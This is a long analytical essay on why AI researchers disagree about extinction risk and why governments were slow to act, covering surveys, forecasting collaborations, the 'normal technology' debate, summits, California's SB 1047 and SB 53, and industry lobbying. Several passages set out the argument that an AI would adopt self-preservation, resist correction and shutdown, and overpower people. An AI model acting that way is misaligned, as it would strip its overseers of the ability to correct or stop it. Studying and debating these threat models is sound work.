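In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of the field's two largest conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented two arguments to them, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would give a powerful system such a badly chosen goal. These reasons may be poor, but the researchers who gave them understood the arguments well enough to object to them.

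Field's survey is the most direct test of whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism. He emailed about 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. He asked how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for Bostrom's idea that very different goals would lead an AI to similar means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a slip.)

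This is less serious than it sounds. Researchers specialise, so 41% of the same experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means.

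The people who knew the term tended to worry more. The correlation between knowing it and agreeing that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in this belief (the square of the correlation). The difference looks larger for another term, "scalable oversight", which means supervising more capable systems and is what Marks works on. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

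Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. About ten of his 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he found through the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work. They know the vocabulary from their job, which they took because they were worried. This small group alone could produce a good part of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Views also affect familiarity among everyone else, though less visibly, because researchers who find the danger plausible read more about it than those who find it silly.

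Field ran an experiment that could separate the two directions. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. If people were less concerned because they didn't know the arguments, those who read a warning should have become more worried than those who read the news article. They did, slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 respondents got that far, or about 22 for each reading, and the reading took less than five minutes. So the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a large one.

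The content of a reading may matter too. In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 randomly selected machine-learning researchers several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces, usually written by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which are unusually direct about the possibility of catastrophe, were unpopular. Choosing readings that researchers like may therefore mean leaving out the warning.

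The newest test comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why superhuman AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 listeners' estimates of the danger before and after the event. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the change depended heavily on how much people already knew.

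| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is reasonable evidence that some people are less concerned because they don't know the argument, since hearing it made them more concerned. It is also evidence that the effect is limited, because none of the ten experts became more worried, and people who already know the argument learn little from hearing it again.

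The study is limited because Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, there was no comparison group, and people answered the second survey minutes after hearing him. They had also chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates before the talk were about ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey. Ten experts are too few to show that the talk reassured anyone. Before Soares spoke, the listeners who knew most about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew least, unlike in Field's study, where people more familiar with the subject were more concerned.

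### Do researchers believe what suits them?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is the best-known researcher to have changed sides and tried to explain why it took him so long. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years but had not taken them very seriously, because he thought human-level AI was at least decades away. Because of ChatGPT, he came to think it might arrive in five to twenty years. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that people want to think of their work as good for the world, and that it is painful for a researcher to consider that he may have helped make something terribly destructive. He wrote that the natural reaction is to brush the thought aside or take comfort in arguments that excuse him.

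Bengio's account of his own bias is believable, and he had no reason to make himself look bad. But he was judging his old opinion after he had abandoned it, and people often blame bias for past mistakes when they only lacked evidence. He says he also had an honest reason for his earlier view, which was that the technology seemed far off. When a surprising new system removed that reason, he changed his mind within months.

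The usual reply is that people who warn about AI have incentives too. A safety researcher's grants, reputation and friendships may all depend on the danger being real. An institute that exists to prevent extinction would lose its donors if everyone decided that there was no such risk. Warning about a technology can also make someone famous, which rarely happens to people who say it will probably turn out all right. This is a reasonable point, although some people who warn have plainly lost money because of their opinions, as Coxon did when he gave up his Anthropic shares.

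If salaries made researchers sceptical of AI risk, those in industry should be less worried than academics. Karanam found that 3% of each group named existential risk. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but with only about 18 industry respondents, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons are weak tests because machine learning professors also have careers in AI.

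Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, make a better comparison because most have no connection to AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that brought them together with specialists who study such risks for a living. The superforecasters, most of whom had no AI career to protect, were less pessimistic than the specialists, above all about AI. Hubinger at Anthropic and Nanda at Google DeepMind have a great deal to lose if the world turns against AI, yet both put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Motivated reasoning surely affects some individuals on both sides, but it is a poor predictor of which side someone will take.

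Whatever LeCun's motives are, somebody still has to answer his argument that countermeasures will keep pace with threats.

### How the same evidence leads to 0.1% and 25%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and experts concerned about AI worked together to find the source of their disagreement. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The full account came out in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

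They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain this gap. The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. Like the other group, they saw about a 90% chance that it would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

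The two groups differed over what would happen after that. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very capable AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or some other very severe harm, such as the loss of half the population.

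These differences arose because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of other large mammals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

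The number of steps in an argument matters a good deal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument that humans could lose control of AI roughly as follows.

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its goal, the AI will probably adopt intermediate aims such as self-preservation.
3. AI systems may improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
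4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the AI, it will resist.
5. A superintelligent AI would win.

Suppose someone gives each step a 76% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all five is

0.76⁵ ≈ 25%

Someone else gives each step a 25% chance and gets

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

These happen to be the two groups' medians at the start of the project. Now suppose the concerned side persuades the sceptic that one step is certain. He still gives each of the other four steps a 25% chance, so his estimate rises to 0.4% and he still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. The participants did not calculate in this way, and anyone who came to accept one step would probably find the others more plausible too. But the arithmetic may help explain why two people can argue productively for weeks and end up nearly as far apart as they began.

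The search for cruxes had a similar result. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would move them more than theory. AI agents have since broken into real systems, so people can now begin to check whether such demonstrations do move the sceptics more.

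*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, reached a similar diagnosis by a very different method. The researchers analysed eight years of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, using several language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. Where two conclusions contradicted each other, the models looked for the premises that caused the contradiction.

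Causal beliefs accounted for 40% of the roots of the speakers' disagreements, forecasts for 26%, and values for just 11%. Facts about the present accounted for only 19%, though they made up 39% of what the speakers said. LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, agree about what current systems can do, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to block harmful ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks the systems will keep modifying themselves and that nobody will get a second chance after the first serious failure.

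Podcast guests are an unusual sample. Language models made most of the judgments, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. More importantly, Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they believe something. A researcher who rejects the warnings because they are painful would not say so on a podcast, but would talk about causes and forecasts instead. The sceptical superforecasters are therefore better evidence against motivated reasoning than anything in the transcripts.

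### The case that AI is a normal technology

The fullest sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades and with people still in charge.

Much of their argument concerns the time between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations rearrange themselves to benefit. Speeding up the first stage does not necessarily speed up the rest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further.

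Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or weapons, and that people will not give it this access unless it has proved itself on less important work. An AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would surely have misunderstood many smaller jobs first, and its owners would have noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on alignment in any case. They say companies can limit a system's access, monitor it and protect their computers against it, as they already do with untrustworthy people and software.

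They mainly dispute the third and fifth steps of the five-step argument. They doubt that self-improvement will suddenly produce something far beyond human control, and they don't think that greater intelligence automatically brings victory. They argue that if nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction, governments should be wary of drastic measures to prevent it. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, they say, would concentrate power in those companies and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. They would rather make society resilient enough to cope with whatever goes wrong.

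The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the main reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in July 2025. The group pointed out that people were already adopting chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, including for medical and legal work, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect caution. It also argued that the most dangerous stage might not require public adoption, because a developer could use its own AI to build better AI inside the company, however slowly hospitals and factories changed.

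This second objection seems stronger to me. We can learn a good deal from the history of electric motors about when AI will transform a hospital, but little about what happens in a laboratory whose owners are eager to automate it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research needs slow and expensive experiments as well as clever ideas. How much those experiments would slow progress is a question about causes, and neither side can settle it by argument.

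Both sides later narrowed the dispute. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, explaining that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached something like full human ability, and that it would not be normal if it got there in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was still unsolved and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to accelerate its own research. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how soon such systems will arrive and how fast things will move afterwards, as one would expect from the podcast study.

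### How far argument moves experts

Arguing clearly helped these researchers find where they disagreed, but there is much less evidence that it changes experts' estimates of the risk. In the earlier forecasting tournament, participants had four months for discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's views much.

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but even that drop was not all due to the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

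Researchers in other fields are stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more precise idea of when it applied.

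The 2022 interviews produced the most encouraging result for people who want to persuade researchers. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are impressive figures for a single conversation, even allowing for some politeness towards the interviewer. But a lasting effect on beliefs need not mean greater worry, and many of these researchers had never heard of alignment before, which makes them more like the newcomers at Harvard than like LeCun.

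On this evidence, a good explanation can shift the views of people new to the subject by perhaps ten percentage points, at least for an evening, but it has little effect on those who already know the arguments. Many researchers were new to the subject in 2022. After years of headlines, fewer must be now, so each new essay warning about AI will probably have less effect than the early ones did.

People who warn about AI risk may not need to persuade sceptics to raise their estimates. Several of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. Even the sceptics' final median of 0.12% implies nearly 10 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such small estimates are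 too unreliable to guide policy. But a sceptic who accepts his own estimate already has grounds to support some costly precautions, and it may be easier to persuade him of that than to raise his estimate to 20%.

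## Why do governments hear warnings and still not act?

Governments often prepare for dangers that experts dispute. They stockpile vaccines for outbreaks that may never come and pay for armies for wars they think unlikely. Disagreement among AI researchers therefore cannot fully explain why most governments did so little about the warnings between 2023 and mid-2026. Officials also had many other problems to deal with and little to gain at elections from preventing a disaster, and an industry that wanted few rules lobbied them often. Some had defensible reasons to wait.

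### Attention and timing

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment, which had suddenly become a national worry. He argued that public alarm about most domestic crises reflects a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than changes in real conditions. The political scientist Matthew Cahn summarises the cycle roughly as follows.

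1. Experts and campaigners recognise a problem, but the public does not.
2. A crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and their support softens.
4. Intense interest declines.
5. The issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", in which interest occasionally revives.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem and many benefited from its cause. Both are true of the risk of extinction from AI, since nobody has suffered from it yet and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The cycle matters because governments tend to act when the public is concerned. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that government organisations were most active when public concern was at its peak or just after.

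Attention alone does not produce a law. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory that three things must coincide. Policymakers must be paying attention to a problem. Specialists must already have a policy for it, discussed and revised until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues. The people in office must be willing and able to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

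A major policy takes years to work out, but attention can move on within weeks. People who want a law therefore have to write it before anyone is interested and wait for a suitable crisis. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only if they know a solution exists. If so, a warning without a workable proposal can fail earlier than it seems to, because a minister who sees no solution soon stops thinking about the problem.

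Kingdon's theory is easy to apply and hard to refute, because whenever a law passes, somebody can say that the three streams must have met. Scholars applied it at least 311 times between 2000 and 2014, to at least 65 countries, and few kept closely to his original concepts. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, also objects that the framework ignores situations in which policymakers know very little. AI is surely one of these. But Kingdon's claim that the policy has to be ready first is specific enough to check.

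The European Union's AI Act supports the idea that governments act more readily on warnings when they already have a bill to amend. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate uses of AI in areas such as hiring and policing. When ChatGPT made the subject urgent, European legislators added duties for developers of general AI models to the existing bill, and they reached agreement in December 2023. The American Congress had no comparable bill ready, and it held many hearings and forums that year without passing a law on the safety of advanced AI.

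### From Bletchley to Paris

In the years before ChatGPT, the risk of catastrophe from AI was in what Downs called the pre-problem stage. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* reviewed 63 US government strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical harm.

Alarm about AI grew in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two open letters that spring. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and several frontier developers agreed to let governments examine new models before release. The signatories promised to cooperate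 on research and meet again, but they did not commit to any restrictions.

Countries with very different interests rarely agree on more at a first meeting than they did at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A minister who left the summit convinced by the warnings would also have struggled to find a policy to adopt. Campaigners for a six-month pause in training more powerful models had not explained in detail how a government would enforce it, and proposals to license large models were only a few months old.

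At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. The French government held the third summit in Paris in February 2025, under the name AI Action Summit instead of AI Safety Summit. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

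About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, in which safety was one topic among many. The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and didn't address national security enough, and a few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept testing models, so its language changed more than its work. India named the next summit, held in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

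Kingdon's account fits this shift better than Downs's, since the problem remained on the agenda while the people in power lost interest in the policy. Downs's theory would explain the shift by public boredom, but Americans had not become less worried. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. Very few named AI as the country's most important problem in those years, so a politician could ignore their concern at little political risk. The politics had plainly changed. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and European leaders had begun to fear that their economies were falling behind.

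Public attention to AI can also return. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Warnings that come too early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and people who doubt later warnings still bring it up.

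Most research on false alarms concerns the weather, where forecasters issue many warnings and researchers can count how many were false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), presumably because residents had learned to take warnings less seriously. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed people in South Carolina whom officials had told to evacuate for hurricanes that then struck elsewhere. But those false alarms made little difference to whether people would leave next time. People seem to forgive a false alarm more readily if they can see that the danger was real and narrowly missed them.

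People who warn about AI are at a disadvantage because nobody can watch an AI catastrophe miss their state and hit the next one. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the warning was wrong or that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

How much a quiet period should count against a warning depends on what the warner predicted. Take an official who gives a warning a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that, if it is right, disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of three quiet years is then 0.9³, or 73%, if the warning is right and 100% if it is wrong. After three quiet years, the official should therefore believe the warning with probability

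(0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 42%

That is a small drop. If the warner had said disaster was 90% likely within three years, the same calculation would give 9%, and the official would be right to stop listening.

Someone who warns of disaster by an early date gets attention now but may lose it if the date passes without one. Leaving out the date avoids that risk, but governments find it hard to put an undated danger ahead of next month's budget. The extinction statement signed in May 2023 gave no date. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI developers fear extinction before 2030 gives one, and people will remember it in 2030 if extinction hasn't happened.

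### What voters reward

Officials who believe a warning may still gain nothing by acting on it. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which studied floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters in the United States. From 1985 to 2004, these disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparation, or about 6 cents on preparation for every dollar of relief.

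Healy and Malhotra studied whether voters encouraged this. They combined federal spending records with disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, for nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for the national swing. Comparing different counties could mislead, because Gulf coast counties, for example, get more relief than counties in Vermont and also differ from them politically for reasons unrelated to hurricanes.

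One study found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but spending on preparation had no detectable effect on votes. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Across the country, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Yet preparation was worth a great deal. They reached their estimate of its value like this:

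1. Spending 1% more on preparation over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced damage in the following term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved $49.4 million.
3. Each extra dollar therefore saved $7.37 in a single term.
4. Flood defences last longer than one term but wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest, a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in all.

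The $15 estimate is imprecise. Given the margin of error that Healy and Malhotra report for the second step, the true figure could plausibly be between about $3 and $27, though even $3 is a good return on a dollar. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra note that the best project it turned down would probably have saved less.

In their data, voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, such as money for farmers who had lost their crops. They did not reward relief that benefited everyone, such as grants for clearing debris. So voters may favour relief because they notice money paid to them, rather than because they prefer cure to prevention as such. An AI safety law pays nobody directly, and the people who would have died without it don't know that it saved them.

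Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that the public does care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted the government also favored prevention. Support persisted when respondents were given opposing arguments. Voters also approved state and city ballot measures for disaster prevention as often as other measures.

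Choosing prevention is easy in a survey because nobody has to give up a new road to pay for it, although some of the questions did mention higher taxes. Still, both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters want prevention but seldom hear which politicians provided it, because television crews film rescue boats and ignore drainage works. Legislators also misread voters, typically thinking they care more about help after disasters than about preparing for them, according to research summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

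Prevention earns few votes under either explanation, so the difference matters little to a politician deciding how to vote this year, but it matters more to reformers. If voters were indifferent to prevention, reformers would have to change what people want, which is hard. Telling voters who voted for what might be enough if they only lack information. The polls on AI look more like the second case, since about half of Americans were worried about AI for years before politicians expected that worry to hurt them politically.

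### How officials take bad news

Officials may also discount a warning without meaning to. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with 400 people, most of whom they met at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

Participants considered a hypothetical aid programme and estimated how much it would raise school enrolment, spreading their bets over a range of possible results. They then saw findings from two more studies. At random, these included a result either two percentage points better or two points worse than the participant had expected. Finally they gave a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved towards the evidence:

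new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (evidence − old estimate)

A person's *k* is 0 if they ignore the evidence and 1 if they adopt it completely. The odds of moving more than halfway towards the evidence were about twice as high after good news as after bad news. Both kinds of news differed from expectations by the same amount, so an unbiased person should have had the same *k* for both.

Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the studies were, though this result was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after seeing six typical studies, the average participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and would be too confident in that estimate. Government officials began with the highest expectations and were more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

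A warning about AI is bad news for a minister who hopes that AI will make his country richer. If he reacts as the participants in this experiment did, a reassuring study will change his beliefs more than an equally good alarming one. But the bias was modest, and the bad news in the experiment was only that a school programme worked less well than hoped. Nobody has shown that officials react in the same way to warnings of catastrophe, which could frighten them into over-reacting. Researchers were not measurably less biased than officials, so replacing politicians with scientists would not obviously help. Officials do also respond to evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian mayors changed their beliefs when they heard research findings.

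### A veto in California and what followed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have been the first American law aimed at catastrophes from advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

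Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message he accepted the warning behind it, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to the remedy. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when nobody used it for anything risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and asked a group of experts to help write them.

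A year later to the day he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Audits by outsiders | Yearly | None |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that did harm | Up to $1 million a violation |

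Part of Newsom's case looked stronger after the veto. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and claimed to have spent far less than $100 million on training it. But Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 too covers only the largest models, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The more important difference between the bills seems to be that SB 53 requires much less of the companies.

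This is close to what Kingdon meant by softening, in which specialists trim a proposal until enough people can accept it. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. Both states therefore heeded the warnings to some extent, though how much depends on what one thinks they needed to do. In a column in The Progressive, a student points out that Californian companies must report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days but that no agency has the power to do anything about it. The student proposes that legislators write emergency powers now so that they are ready when a crisis makes it possible to pass them, much as Kingdon would have advised.

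Meanwhile, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In a framework published in March 2026, his administration urged Congress to override those laws and replace them with light national rules.

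A fair argument for a single national standard is that following fifty different laws is expensive for a small company. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so a patchwork of state laws might even protect them from competitors. But Congress had not passed a national standard for catastrophic risk, so overriding the state laws would have removed the only American rules on it.

### The argument from China

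American politicians who opposed regulation usually said that it would help China. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Companies make the same argument about their competitors. The argument about China has some force, because a Chinese government with much better AI than anyone else could threaten other countries, and the United States cannot easily check what happens in Chinese laboratories.

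The strength of the argument that safety rules would help China catch up depends on how much a rule would slow American companies. It is a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a weak one to the laws that American states have passed. If American companies stopped training new models for two years, Chinese companies would probably catch up. A requirement to publish a safety plan would take a few employees' time at a company such as Google. Even if complying with California's SB 53 delayed each new model by a week, that would matter only to someone who thought a week would decide the contest, and such a person should worry far more about chips and electricity.

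China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required its companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and submit them to security reviews, though the reviews mostly concern political content.

### Money in elections

In August 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry announced Leading the Future, a political committee that would support candidates who favoured light national regulation and oppose those who did not. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, with his wife Anna. The committee raised $125 million that year. Meta put about $65 million into committees of its own, mostly for state elections.

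Supporters of regulation organised too. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a group called Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Public First hoped to raise at least $50 million in total, but even with $50 million, the industry's committees would still have had nearly four times as much.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending millions against one candidate in a Manhattan primary can discourage legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills, even if he wins.

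The founders of Leading the Future were copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto committee called Fairshake and its allies spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had been hard on the industry, and he lost. Many politicians concluded that opposing a wealthy industry could lose them their seats, though Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points. Committees also prefer to back likely winners, so their success rates exaggerate their influence. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November 2026 is also a poor measure of what its spending achieved.

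Money probably has the most effect on issues that voters ignore. Legislators who hear about AI only from donors have little reason to resist them, but if constituents ask about it at every meeting, legislators have to weigh those constituents' votes against the advertisements donors can pay for.

### Access to the president: the H200

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, shows that a company can influence policy without winning an election. In 2022 the American government began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, because security officials feared that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military and help Chinese developers catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the restrictions only gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that the United States would be better off if Chinese developers depended on American technology.

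In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government to receive a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was far more powerful than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump, had lobbied the administration for months. On the day Trump announced the decision, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a ring that smuggled the same kind of chip to China.

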